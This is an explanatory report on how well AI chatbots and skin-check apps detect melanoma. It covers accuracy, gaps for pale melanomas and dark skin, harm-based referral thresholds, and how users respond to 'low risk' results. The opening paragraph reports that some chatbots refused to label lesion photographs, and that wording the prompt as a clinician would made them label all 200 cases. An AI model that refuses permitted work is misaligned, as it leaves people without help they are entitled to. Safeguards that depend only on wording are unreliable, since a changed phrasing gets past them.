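Several newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to label the photographs. Andrei and colleagues take this as a sign that developers know how unreliable the models are, though it could also reflect legal caution. For a person at home, a refusal that sends them to a doctor is safer than a wrong "benign". But refusals depend on how the user words the request. In October 2026 Lynch worded the prompt as a clinician might, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 refused any of the 200 cases.

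In Lynch's test, the most recent, GPT-6 Astra correctly named 8 of the 30 melanomas, Claude Fable 5.1 named 11, and the retrained network from 2015 named 13. The order may be different if they are judged by whether their labels would send a patient to a doctor. GPT-6 Astra mistook another 14 melanomas for basal cell carcinoma, so it labeled at least 22 of the 30 as cancer. The network mistook 14 for harmless growths, so it gave at most 16 a label that would send someone to a doctor.

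GPT-6 Astra was that safe partly because it overdiagnosed basal cell carcinoma, labelling 75 lesions with it when only 25 had the disease. It correctly identified just 16 of the 50 moles. All three systems would probably do worse for people at home, who don't have dermoscopic images.

### The melanomas that software misses most

Tools are often worse at detecting melanoma than skin cancer in general. GPT-6 Astra named all 25 basal cell carcinomas in Lynch's test but only about a quarter of the melanomas. In Shah and Agarwal's test, the four tools together missed 53 percent of cancers and 62.5 percent of melanomas. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports that even DERM+, a strong clinical system that reads dermoscopic images, caught a smaller share of melanomas (93.7 percent) than of basal cell carcinomas (99.2 percent) or squamous cell carcinomas (100 percent). An overall figure for skin cancer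 can therefore overstate how well a tool detects melanoma, the skin cancer most likely to kill, so a buyer should ask for the melanoma figure separately.

Melanomas without pigment are the biggest gap in the evidence. Freeman and colleagues put amelanotic melanoma at 2 to 8 percent of all melanomas, but most of the studies they reviewed accepted only pigmented lesions, so their results cannot show how an app would handle a pink or skin-coloured melanoma. One of Lynch's cases was a melanoma under 0.8 mm thick with very little pigment, which GPT-6 Astra classified as a basal cell carcinoma with 95 percent confidence. Claude Fable 5.1 and the older network both classified it as a melanoma, so the picture contained the necessary clues.

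Early melanomas can also lack the uneven shape and colour that people associate with the disease. Andrei and colleagues suspect that this explains the 20 cancers that all three chatbots missed, because the models have learned mostly from textbook examples. This is a plausible guess, but they did not sort the missed cancers by thickness or type. A chatbot given one close-up also cannot compare the spot with the person's other moles. Dermatologists do this routinely, looking for the "ugly duckling" that differs from the rest.

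In Basel, SkinVision's app missed one melanoma, which at 0.9 mm was thin enough to count as early. The two other AI systems in the study each missed a different one, 0.3 mm and 0.7 mm thick. Those systems used dermoscopic images and their own cameras, whereas the three chatbots were all given the same photograph. With only six melanomas, this is at most a hint that a second check helps more when it uses a different kind of picture.

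### Skin tone

Many tests leave out people with the darkest skin. The Basel study by Jahn and colleagues and the test of SkinScreener on users' photographs both excluded people with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest of the scale's six types. The accuracy figures for both products therefore do not apply to people with these skin types.

Shah and Agarwal divided their photographs equally among three groups of skin types. The four tools together caught 43 percent of cancers on the lightest skin (types I and II), 56 percent on types III and IV, and 41 percent on the darkest (types V and VI). A difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in six, and each group contained only 17 cancers. The tools named the exact diagnosis less often as skin got darker, from 25 percent of the time on the lightest skin to 18 percent on the darkest. The study therefore gives strong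 evidence that the tools perform poorly on all skin tones, but weak evidence that their performance differs by skin tone.

Older research on the same image collection, summarised by Shah and Agarwal, found a clearer gap between light and dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues tested three algorithms in 2022, and all three were better at separating cancers from harmless lesions on light skin. The areas under the curve were 0.72, 0.64 and 0.61 on skin types I and II, and 0.57, 0.55 and 0.50 on types V and VI, where 0.50 is no better than chance. A 2025 study found that ChatGPT's diagnostic accuracy was 20 percent lower for people with skin of colour.

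A shortage of pictures of dark skin is part of the cause. Photographs of skin types V and VI make up only 10.5 percent of the skin images in medical textbooks, according to research that Shah and Agarwal cite. Classifiers may also have trouble with acral melanoma, which would add to the gap. A tool that has not been tested on dark skin and acral sites should display that fact before the user takes a photograph.

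### Compared with doctors, and with no help at all

Doctors also miss melanomas. Practical Dermatology's *Naked Eye, Smart Phone Apps May Miss Melanomas* reported on a set of 2018 Cochrane reviews that covered inspection by eye as well as apps. Judging an app fairly requires comparing its assessment with a doctor's assessment of the same lesion.

In the Basel study, the dermatologists and the app each caught five of the six melanomas. The dermatologists correctly cleared 93 percent of the other lesions that went to histopathology, against 60 percent for the app. The melanoma the dermatologists missed was assessed by one with less than two years' experience. The dermatologists had the advantage of examining patients in person and using dermoscopy. Their suspicions also helped determine which lesions went to histopathology, so the study could not count any melanoma that neither they nor the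 two imaging systems suspected.

A larger comparison, by Anriot and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology* (2026), tested physicians against three AI models, including a recent one called PanDerm. When choosing among nine diagnostic categories, dermatologists with more than ten years' experience were right 74.2 percent of the time, according to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer (2026). The best version of PanDerm was right 72.2 percent of the time, and an older type of network 56.7 percent. PanDerm did better than physicians with less than three years' experience and about as well as those with three to ten.

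When the task was only to separate harmless lesions from malignant ones, PanDerm cleared 94 percent of the harmless lesions, against 65 percent for the physicians, but experts caught the most cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) gives PanDerm a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. With a specificity of 94 percent, that implies a sensitivity of about 70 percent, so PanDerm missed roughly three cancers in ten.

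The physicians accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. PanDerm's balance may suit a clinic, where a doctor looks at every lesion and the software mainly prevents unnecessary biopsies. It would suit unsupervised use poorly, because nobody else will look at the lesions the software clears.

General practitioners (GPs) are the more realistic comparison for many users, because a GP is the first doctor they would see, but the evidence on GPs is more limited. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Detect Malignant Skin Lesions*, a review, describes a study of a Google tool in which primary care physicians agreed with the reference diagnosis 48 percent of the time on their own and 58 percent with the tool's help. Nurse practitioners went from 46 to 58 percent. These figures cover skin conditions in general, and they count exact diagnoses, although a GP who cannot name a lesion can still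 refer the patient. They therefore do not show how often a GP would send a melanoma patient home.

Software performs best when it reads dermoscopic images in clinics. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, lists results for DERM, the British software whose labels changed with the phone. In a 2019 study, DERM caught 78.5 percent of melanomas with an iPhone and 71.1 percent with a Samsung Galaxy. In a 2023 study at two British sites, an early version caught 165 of 173 melanomas with a specificity of about 60 percent. A later version caught all 76 melanomas and cleared about 80 percent of the other lesions, so its sensitivity and specificity added up to about 80 points more than guessing would give.

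These results show that software can detect melanoma well, but they do not carry over to a phone app. Clinic staff photographed the lesions through a magnifying lens, and someone had already judged them suspicious. A developer who cites such figures for a home product should have to repeat the test with photographs that users take themselves.

The studies above compare tools with histopathology or with doctors, but a person at home often chooses between an app and their own judgement. Suppose that people without an app would see a doctor about 60 of every 100 melanomas they notice, and that an app flags 50 of the 100. If everyone followed the app's result, doctors would see ten fewer melanomas. If people went whenever they were worried or the app flagged the mole, and their mistakes were unrelated to the app's, doctors would see 80 (100 − 40 × 0.5). The real gain would be smaller, because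 people and apps both tend to miss pale and early melanomas.

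## Setting the threshold between "low risk" and "see a doctor"

No threshold separates melanomas perfectly from harmless moles, because their scores overlap. An early melanoma may score lower than an odd-looking but harmless mole, so any threshold low enough to flag the melanoma also flags the mole. The designer is therefore choosing how many false alarms to accept for each additional melanoma caught, even if the team never states that number.

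### Ten thousand photographed moles

As an illustration, suppose people photograph 10,000 moles, of which 50 (one in 200) are melanomas, and the tool has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 78 percent. Freeman and colleagues report that sensitivity and specificity for the revised SkinVision app used with its questions to the patient. Both figures come from a clinic and cover cancers and precancers together, so a tool used at home might well do worse on melanoma.

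The tool flags 40 of the 50 melanomas (80 percent) and clears the other 10. It clears 7,761 of the 9,950 harmless moles (78 percent) and flags the other 2,189. Of the 2,229 flagged moles, 40 are melanomas, or 1.8 percent. Of the 7,771 "low risk" moles, 10 are melanomas, or about 1 in 777. That is about a quarter of the 1 in 200 chance before the check.

The table repeats the sum for a tool that flags nearly everything, and for the first tool in a group where melanoma is more common:

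| Per 10,000 moles | Example tool | Tool that flags nearly everything | Example tool, higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 80% and 78% | 98% and 10% | 80% and 78% |
| Melanomas | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Melanomas caught | 40 | 49 | 240 |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 1 | 60 |
| False alarms | 2,189 | 8,955 | 2,134 |
| Chance that a flagged mole is melanoma | 1 in 56 | 1 in 184 | 1 in 10 |
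| Residual risk after "low risk" | 1 in 777 | 1 in 996 | 1 in 127 |

The second tool resembles the two apps in the 2026 test that caught all 20 melanomas with a specificity of 15 percent or less. It misses one melanoma instead of ten but sends 90 percent of users to a doctor, and a mole it flags is hardly more likely to be melanoma than an unchecked mole. Its "low risk" result is only slightly more reassuring than the first tool's, because it clears so few moles that one missed melanoma is a noticeable share of them.

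In the higher-risk group, 3 percent of the lesions are melanomas. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports that share in one set of lesions that GPs had urgently referred to a Birmingham hospital (140 of 4,635). Someone in this group whose mole the tool clears still has a 1 in 127 chance of melanoma, which is higher than the average user's chance in the first example before taking a photograph.

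All these figures are per mole, and many people will check several. If errors on different moles were unrelated, someone who checked ten harmless moles with the first tool would have a 92 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.78¹⁰). Errors on one person's moles are probably related, which would lower that chance, but a tool whose specificity seems tolerable for one mole can still flag most people who check their whole skin.

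### Why "99.9 percent right" sounds better than it is

In the first example, the tool clears one in five melanomas, yet 99.87 percent of its "low risk" results are correct. A company could truthfully advertise that its "low risk" result is right 99.9 percent of the time. But melanoma is so rare that calling every mole "low risk" without examining it would be right 99.5 percent of the time.

The figure can even rank tools in the wrong order. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised DermaSensor, a device for doctors who are not dermatologists. According to *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care*, it detected 95.5 percent of skin cancers in its main trial, but only 96.6 percent of its negative results were correct. The trial's figures imply that about 14 percent of the lesions were cancers, so even a few missed cancers made up a noticeable share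 of the negative results. By this measure DermaSensor looks worse than the example tool, even though the example tool's miss rate for melanoma is more than four times DermaSensor's miss rate for skin cancer. A buyer should ask how many of every 100 melanomas a tool labels low risk, and how common melanoma was in the study.

### Deriving the cut-off

Let p be the chance that a lesion is melanoma, C the harm of a needless visit and M the harm of a missed melanoma. If the tool sends the user to a doctor, the visit is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. If the tool clears the lesion, the expected harm is p × M. Referral is the better choice when

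p × M > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + M).

If a missed melanoma is 200 times as harmful as a needless visit, the cut-off is 1/201, or about 0.5 percent.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine almost 50 years ago. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) defines both harms as differences. M is the extra harm of missing a melanoma compared with catching it now, so it excludes harm the disease would have done anyway. If a user would have seen a doctor the same week despite the result, M is close to zero.

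With a cut-off of 0.5 percent, the example tool gives the right advice for both flagged moles, which have a 1.8 percent chance of being melanoma, and cleared moles, which have a 0.13 percent chance. In the higher-risk group, cleared moles still have a 0.8 percent chance, which is above the cut-off, so people in that group should see a doctor whatever the result. The tool could help them only by prompting a visit they would otherwise have skipped.

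The same arithmetic can compare whole policies. The last three columns below count each needless visit as one unit of harm and each missed melanoma as 50, 200 or 1,000 units, for the 10,000 moles with 50 melanomas:

| Policy | Missed melanomas | Needless visits | Harm if M = 50 | Harm if M = 200 | Harm if M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Tool with 80% sensitivity, 78% specificity | 10 | 2,189 | 2,689 | 4,189 | 12,189 |
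| Tool with 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 5 | 1,990 | 2,240 | 2,990 | 6,990 |
| Tool with 98% sensitivity, 10% specificity | 1 | 8,955 | 9,005 | 9,155 | 9,955 |
| Send everybody | 0 | 9,950 | 9,950 | 9,950 | 9,950 |

At a ratio of 200, the example tool does less than half the harm of sending everybody to a doctor or sending nobody. At 50 it does slightly more harm than sending nobody, and at 1,000 it does more than sending everybody. The tool that flags nearly everything is never much better than telling all users to see a doctor, which costs nothing to build.

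Researchers often present the same calculation as net benefit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* defines it as the share of true positives minus the share of false positives, with each false positive weighted by the odds at the cut-off. At a ratio of 200, the example tool's 40 melanomas and 2,189 false alarms are equivalent to finding 29 melanomas with no false alarms. The tool that flags nearly everything is equivalent to finding four.

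### Who should set the ratio

No experiment can show that a missed melanoma is 200 times as bad as a wasted appointment. Doctors usually make such comparisons by intuition. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, for example, clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

Existing medical cut-offs imply a judgement about how much more harmful a missed cancer is than an unnecessary referral or removal. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, uses a 3 percent chance of cancer as its threshold for urgent referral by GPs (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*). That threshold counts a missed cancer as about 32 times as harmful as an unnecessary urgent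 referral (97/3). For the decision to cut out a lesion, *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) considered cut-offs from 2 to 20 percent, which correspond to ratios from 49 down to 4.

A home tool should probably use a lower cut-off than any of these. A GP who decides against an urgent referral has examined the patient and can still book a follow-up or refer them routinely. Someone whose mole an app clears may have no further contact with a clinician. People the app flags also usually start with an ordinary appointment, which costs less than an urgent specialist slot or a biopsy.

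An FDA advisory panel discussed devices for lay users in July 2022. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary* (2022), the panel agreed that the risks of false negatives are very high but wanted the cost and psychological effect of false positives weighed as well. It also recommended stricter minimum sensitivity and specificity for stand-alone devices than for those that assist a clinician. The minutes (FDA, 2022) record a consensus that devices for laypeople should meet essentially the same standards as those for professionals, though some members wanted more rigorous ones.

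The developer is badly placed to set the ratio alone because its incentives don't match the harm to patients. Frequent alarms make an app annoying to use, and a missed melanoma may bring a lawsuit. The health service that will receive the referrals knows what an appointment costs, and patients know best what a delayed diagnosis means. A reasonable arrangement is for those two groups to agree on a ratio and for the developer to publish the resulting threshold.

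Individual users may still disagree with the agreed figure. Nixon and colleagues reverse the rule for cases in which nobody can put numbers on the harms. Given a chance p, action is worthwhile if under-acting is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as over-acting. For a cleared mole with a residual risk of 1 in 777, a visit is therefore worthwhile if missing a melanoma would be at least 776 times as bad as a needless visit. Someone whose brother died of melanoma may well think it would be, and a tool should not discourage that person from going.

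### Waiting lists change both sides

When appointments are scarce, an unnecessary visit also takes a slot that another patient needed. Thomas and colleagues report that urgent skin cancer referrals in the UK rose from 159,430 in 2009/10 to 506,456 in 2019/20, and that hospitals have often cancelled routine clinics to make room for them. About a quarter of melanomas are found through routine referrals or follow-up appointments, so an unnecessary urgent referral can delay another patient's diagnosis.

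If a shortage doubles C, the ratio falls from 200 to 100 and the cut-off rises to about 1 percent. If the queue is also so long that referral prevents only half as much harm, M halves too, the ratio falls to 50 and the cut-off rises to about 2 percent. Even the moles that the example tool flags, which have a 1.8 percent chance of melanoma, would then fall just below the cut-off.

Raising the threshold for this reason puts the burden of the shortage on people with undetected melanomas. Making the next step cheaper is often better. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) assumed, in costing a London service, that a dermatologist needs 10 minutes to review a case remotely and 15 minutes in person. If C falls by a third, the cut-off falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 percent, and the tool can flag more moles.

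Venkatesh, Raza and Kvedar (2023), in *AI-based skin cancer detection*, propose a moderate-risk category for cases that dermatologists and other trained staff would assess at lower priority. This works if the category leads to an appointment. Apps with three levels have given very different advice for the middle one. Freeman and colleagues found that SkinVision told users to consult a doctor, while Mole Detective told them to monitor the lesion and schedule an annual dermatology visit. When the reviewers counted SkinVision's moderate results as flags, sensitivity rose by 17 to 57 percentage points and specificity fell by 11 to 45. The effective threshold therefore depends on what users do when they read "moderate risk", and Freeman and colleagues expect cautious and less cautious people to react differently.

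### Thresholds that researchers and companies have chosen

On the 10,000 example moles, a tool that just met the benchmarks of the 2026 app test (90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity) would miss five melanomas and raise 1,990 false alarms, with a residual risk of about 1 in 1,600. Fixed benchmarks are easy to apply, but they can reject a tool that is just as good. A tool with 95 percent sensitivity and 75 percent specificity would fail, yet it would do almost the same total harm if one missed melanoma counts as much as 200 false alarms. Among the higher-risk moles, it would do much less harm than the tool that passed, because each point of sensitivity there catches six times as many melanomas.

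Marsden and colleagues wanted to show that DERM, the British clinical system, could spare more people an urgent referral than dermatologists did while catching the same share of cancers. They estimated from published studies that dermatologists would recognise 91.46 percent of skin cancers, and looked for a sensitivity setting within 0.2 percentage points of that. None was that close, so they used the two nearest, 91 and 92.5 percent.

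Those two percentages are 61 and 62 of the 67 cancers in the trial, which suggests that the researchers tuned the settings on the trial's own lesions. If they did, the sensitivity was fixed in advance, and only the specificity was a finding. They also calculated what would have happened with the settings that the company was using in hospitals at the time:

| Setting | Cancers caught, of 67 | Other lesions flagged, of 722 |
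|---|---|---|
| DERM set to 91% | 61 | 121 |
| DERM set to 92.5% | 62 | 145 |
| DERM with live hospital settings | 63 | 193 |
| Dermatologists working from photographs | 65 | 203 |

The trial's dermatologists caught 97 percent of the cancers, well above the published estimate of 91.46 percent that DERM was set to match. Marsden and colleagues suggest that their hospital was unusually experienced. The target also combined three cancers, and basal cell carcinoma, the least dangerous, made up about 70 percent of the expected cases. At the 91 percent setting, DERM classified one of the eight melanomas as benign. The dermatologists also misdiagnosed that lesion as a harmless, damaged growth of blood vessels, but they referred all eight patients for a biopsy or to a specialist clinic. At its live settings, DERM caught all eight melanomas.

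Compared with the 91 percent setting, the live settings flagged 74 more lesions and caught two more cancers. About 2.7 percent of the extra flagged lesions were cancers, close to the 3 percent risk at which NICE wants GPs to refer urgently. Two cancers are far too few to show that the company chose its settings this way, but any developer can make the same comparison. If the percentage of cancers among lesions just above the threshold is much higher than the agreed cut-off, the threshold is too high.

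Matching doctors is a sensible aim for software that works beside them in a clinic. It is a weaker basis for a threshold for home use, because using it there means assuming that the doctors' balance of errors is right and that the lesions checked at home are like those seen in the clinic. The patients in the London trial had already seen a GP who thought their lesions suspicious.

### Separate thresholds for different people and lesions

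The cut-off C/(C + M) can stay the same for every user, but the chance of melanoma varies with age and medical history. If the score comes from the photograph alone, the same score means a higher risk for someone who has already had a melanoma than for a 25-year-old with no risk factors. A tool can combine the score with the user's answers into one probability, or set a lower score threshold for people at higher risk.

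Sometimes no photograph is needed, because the result could not change the advice. A flag from the example tool multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 3.6 (80/22), and a "low risk" result multiplies them by about 0.26 (20/78). At a ratio of 200, the result can change the advice only if the starting chance of melanoma is between roughly 1 in 730 and 1 in 52. A mole below that range stays under the cut-off even if the tool flags it, and one above the range stays over the cut-off even if the tool rates it "low risk". A tool could therefore ask about previous melanoma, rapid growth and bleeding before asking for a photograph, and send some users straight to a doctor.

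A single threshold also gives different groups different rates of false alarm. Marchetti and colleagues tested an open-source algorithm on 603 lesions that dermatologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had decided to biopsy. Sensitivity was 97 percent both below and above the age of 65, but specificity was 46 percent in younger patients and 24 percent in older ones. Specificity was also much lower on the head and neck than on the trunk, and lower for lesions wider than 6 mm. Raising the threshold for older users would reduce their false alarms, but it would also miss melanomas in the group where they were more common. Melanomas made up 23 percent of the older patients' lesions, against 10 percent of the younger patients'.

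Setting a threshold for a group requires data on enough melanomas from that group. Marchetti and colleagues had three melanomas from people with skin type IV, and the DERM trial found no cancers in patients with darker skin. Neither study could support a separate threshold for people with dark skin or show that the shared one is safe for them.

Thresholds can also differ by type of cancer. In the hospital deployments that Thomas and colleagues studied, the company aimed to catch at least 95 percent of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and 90 percent of basal cell carcinomas and precancers. DERM returned the most serious diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crossed, even when a harmless growth was more likely. This approach fits the decision rule, because M is larger for melanoma than for basal cell carcinoma. By the same logic, a home tool should be especially cautious with any firm,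 growing lump, because a missed nodular melanoma leaves little time to correct the mistake.

Lowering the threshold for less dangerous conditions can send people to a doctor about lesions that are unlikely to become cancerous. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that SkinVision's algorithm was preset to flag actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, as high risk, although they put its chance of turning cancerous at about 0.1 percent.

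### Whether the score means the same thing at home

The decision rule compares the cut-off with a probability, so it works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 5 percent of all lesions scoring 0.05 for melanoma are melanomas. The way a network produces its scores does not guarantee this, and the research networks that Young and colleagues tested were overconfident on ordinary clinic photographs. Doctors misjudge probabilities too. The dermatologists in the study by Marchetti and colleagues put the average chance of melanoma at 20 percent before they saw the algorithm's score and 24 percent afterwards, when the true share was 16 percent.

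One cause of poor calibration is a change in prevalence. Suppose a network is well calibrated on its training collection, in which one lesion in five is melanoma. There, a score of 0.10 means a 10 percent chance of melanoma, or odds of 1 to 9. If only one mole in 200 photographed at home is melanoma, the starting odds are about 50 times lower, and the same score means a chance of about 0.2 percent. A designer who still read the score as a 10 percent chance would refer the user, although the actual chance is less than half the 0.5 percent cut-off.

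This correction assumes that melanomas look the same in home photographs as in clinic ones, and that harmless moles do too. But home photographs are blurrier and darker, and the melanomas in them may be at an earlier stage. If blur lowers the scores of melanomas, a threshold that caught 95 percent of them in the clinic will catch fewer at home, and adjusting for prevalence will not reveal the drop. SkinScreener's lower sensitivity on users' own photographs is consistent with this.

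A threshold can carry over to new patients when conditions stay similar. Marchetti and colleagues fixed theirs in advance to reach 95 percent sensitivity, and on new patients it reached 96.8 percent, missing 3 of 95 melanomas. However, the algorithm was both trained and tested on dermoscopic images. Even then, specificity varied with the mix of lesions, from 0 to 45 percent among the five dermatologists who contributed most of them. For one dermatologist, the algorithm flagged all 56 lesions. Overall, it flagged about six in ten of the lesions that were not melanoma, which *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* notes would create a substantial workload if a flag automatically led to a biopsy.

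DERM's makers control the conditions by approving particular combinations of phone and magnifying lens. In their earlier comparison of cameras, Marsden and colleagues reported that live deployments used different thresholds from the study's, and argued for tuning the settings to the population. A home app has to accept whatever phone the user owns. DERM Zero, a certified version launched in July 2026, assesses ordinary smartphone photographs without a lens. *DERM Zero enables clinical grade skin check on smartphone* (O'Shea, 2026) cites the London trial as support, but staff in that trial took every image through a dermoscopic lens. A buyer therefore cannot use the trial's 91 and 92.5 percent settings to determine what threshold suits a plain photograph.

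Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) pooled studies that enrolled patients prospectively and found AI systems comparable to dermatologists at diagnosing melanoma, but called for broader validation in unselected patients. A study of ordinary users could also test calibration by checking whether the share of moles that are melanomas in each band of scores matches the score. The developer would have to repeat the check after each software change.

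Because melanoma is rare, measuring a tool's sensitivity takes a large study. If one photographed mole in 200 is melanoma, a study has to follow up 10,000 moles to include about 50 melanomas. If the tool caught 40 of them, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 66 to 90 percent.

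## What people do after a "low risk" result

In the 10,000-mole example, the tool rates ten melanomas as low risk. The number of diagnoses this delays depends on how users react to the result, and researchers know much less about that than about the software's accuracy.

### Fifty patients who had already contacted their GP

Much of the Dutch discussion starts from AIM HIGH, a small pilot study described in *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* (2023). Between November 2021 and June 2022, 70 people contacted three general practices in Rotterdam, Leiden and Katwijk about a suspicious lesion, and 50 of them took part. Before the appointment, each participant photographed the lesion with SkinVision's app, at home or in the practice, and answered a questionnaire on whether the result would affect their need for the visit. The GP then examined the patient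 without knowing the result, recorded a diagnosis and a plan, and could revise both after seeing the result. Fewer than half of the participants managed to use the app without help.

The researchers had a complete assessment for 45 lesions. Ten were cancers or precancers: six actinic keratoses, two atypical moles, one basal cell carcinoma and one melanoma. The app flagged nine of the ten, including the melanoma, for a sensitivity of 90 percent (the paper gives 90.9 percent, which does not match its own count). It cleared 28 of the 35 harmless lesions, or 80 percent. Of the 28 people with cleared harmless lesions, 15 (54 percent) said the result would reassure them enough to cancel their visit.

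These were stated intentions. All the patients were due to see their GP whatever they answered, so the study could not show who would have cancelled. *Standpunt artificial intelligence in mobile Health mHealth*, from the Dutch dermatologists' society (NVDV), leaves this out of its summary. It describes 54 percent of people with a low-risk rating as feeling reassured enough to stay at home, which a reader could easily take as a record of what they did.

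The sample was also small, and with 15 of 28 the true share could be anywhere from about 34 to 72 percent. *Kunnen we AI inzetten voor het beoordelen van verdachte huidafwijkingen* (Wakkee, 2025), a slide presentation by a dermatologist who worked on the pilot, describes a potential 54 percent reduction in consultations for benign lesions. That figure leaves out the seven people whose harmless lesions the app flagged. Including them lowers it to 43 percent (15 of 35), and that assumes everyone did as they said.

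The study's main weakness as evidence on false reassurance is that all 28 people had harmless lesions. The app wrongly cleared only one person in the study, who had an actinic keratosis and said they would have seen the GP anyway. Nobody knows whether people with a melanoma would be reassured as easily as people with a harmless mole. They might be less easily reassured if the lesion were itching, bleeding or growing, but an early melanoma may do none of these things.

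The paper gives one example of actual behaviour. One person who declined to take part had already used the app on their own, received a low-risk rating and no longer saw a reason to visit the GP. The paper lists this among the reasons for declining and gives no diagnosis for the lesion.

A reassuring result can also influence the doctor. In one case, a GP had planned to refer a patient with a mole to a dermatologist, but booked a check-up at the practice instead after seeing the app's low-risk rating. The mole was harmless, so the change avoided an unnecessary referral. If it had been a melanoma, the change would have delayed the diagnosis even though the patient had kept the appointment.

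SkinVision funded the pilot but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis. Wakkee's team has since begun a follow-up study of whether offering the app to people who want to see their GP about a lesion reduces demand for appointments. In December 2025 it was still recruiting GP practices. According to MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*, Wakkee told a cancer congress in 2026 that a follow-up study of what people actually do was under way. Until its results are available, the 54 percent is a guess based on what 28 people expected to do.

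### Other evidence on staying home and going

A larger study asked the same kind of question about imaginary moles. Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, showed simulated app results to 879 members of a Rotterdam hospital's patient panel. The researchers asked half of them to imagine that they were worried about a mole and the other half that they were merely curious. After each result, participants chose what they would do next. These were their answers when the result came from AI alone:

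| What participants would do | Worried, "low risk" | Curious, "low risk" | Worried, "high risk" | Curious, "high risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the GP the same day or book within a week | 36% | 32% | 93% | 88% |
| Book when they have time, monitor the mole or do nothing | 64% | 68% | 7% | 12% |

Among those who read "low risk", 44 percent of the worried group and 47 percent of the curious group would only monitor the mole or do nothing. Another 20 and 21 percent, respectively, would book an appointment when they had time. Whether they count as delayed depends on how soon they find the time. The 54 percent from AIM HIGH is higher than the share who would stay home if these people are left out, and lower if they are included.

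About a third of a hospital panel, asked to imagine a worrying mole, said they would still book an appointment promptly after a low-risk result. They may act differently with a real mole, and they were not typical of app users. Their average age was 62, about one in five had already had skin cancer, and the researchers expect them to be more engaged with health care than most people. Dutch insurance claims also suggest that many users are not reassured. People whom SkinVision's app had rated only "low risk" were about twice as likely as similar non-users to have claims for benign lesions.

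After a high-risk result, 88 to 93 percent of the Dutch participants said they would book an appointment within a week, but people do not always follow through, even when a doctor refers them. *Early diagnosis of melanoma* (Bouton, Schmeltz and colleagues, 2024) found that among French patients whom GPs had referred to a dermatologist, 25 percent in one group and 34 percent in the other never went. Seeing a GP is usually easier than seeing a specialist, so the share of flagged users who go may lie between the French attendance rates of 66 and 75 percent and the Dutch intentions.

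Companies have a commercial reason to assume that reassurance works. In June 2026 SkinVision announced that 80 percent of its Dutch primary care users had received a low-risk result and "were reassured at home" before scheduling a visit. Taken literally, this counts everyone with a low-risk result as reassured. SkinVision's *Calculate your benefit*, a sales calculator for GP practices, assumes that 90 percent of people with a low-risk result will not book an appointment. For its example practice, that means 270 visits avoided among 375 patients.

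A buyer should treat that percentage as a safety figure too. People with missed melanomas see the same "low risk" message as people with harmless moles, so if the message keeps 90 percent of users at home, it may also keep up to 90 percent of people with missed melanomas at home. A company that advertises fewer appointments should be able to show how many of the people who stayed home had cancer.

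### Reassurance can last for years

Research on other cancers suggests that an all-clear can affect more than the next appointment. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people who saw a doctor about symptoms and were told they did not have cancer. The review calls this a false alarm, but it is relevant here because the patients were reassured. Seven of the studies covered breast cancer, and none was specifically about skin cancer.

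One mechanism was that people attributed new symptoms to the old diagnosis. A woman whose first breast lump had been benign would assume that the next one was too. In a survey of 3,005 Australian women, the most common reason for not seeing a doctor about a breast lump, given by 15.7 percent, was having already seen a doctor about it. A woman who had had four benign biopsies told researchers, "The more biopsies I had, the less concerned I was". Someone who scans a mole every few months and always gets a "low risk" result could become less alert in the same way. Two studies also found that women examined their breasts less after a benign biopsy of a lump they had found themselves.

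The review also found that some patients stayed away because they felt a doctor had dismissed them or feared looking like hypochondriacs. A "low risk" result on a phone could make people feel equally foolish about booking an appointment. Many patients did not know what to do if the symptom continued. Among 242 people with colorectal cancer, diagnosis took 8.2 months on average when the doctor had not explained the next steps, and 3.4 months when the doctor had.

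In the same group, people who first received a non-cancer diagnosis waited 10.2 months for the right one, compared with 2.4 months for the others. Reassurance cannot explain the whole gap, because a wrong diagnosis delays the right one even if the patient returns promptly, and cancers with vague symptoms are harder for both doctors and patients to recognise. Most of the 19 studies were small and asked people with cancer to recall why they had waited, so hindsight and guilt may have affected their answers.

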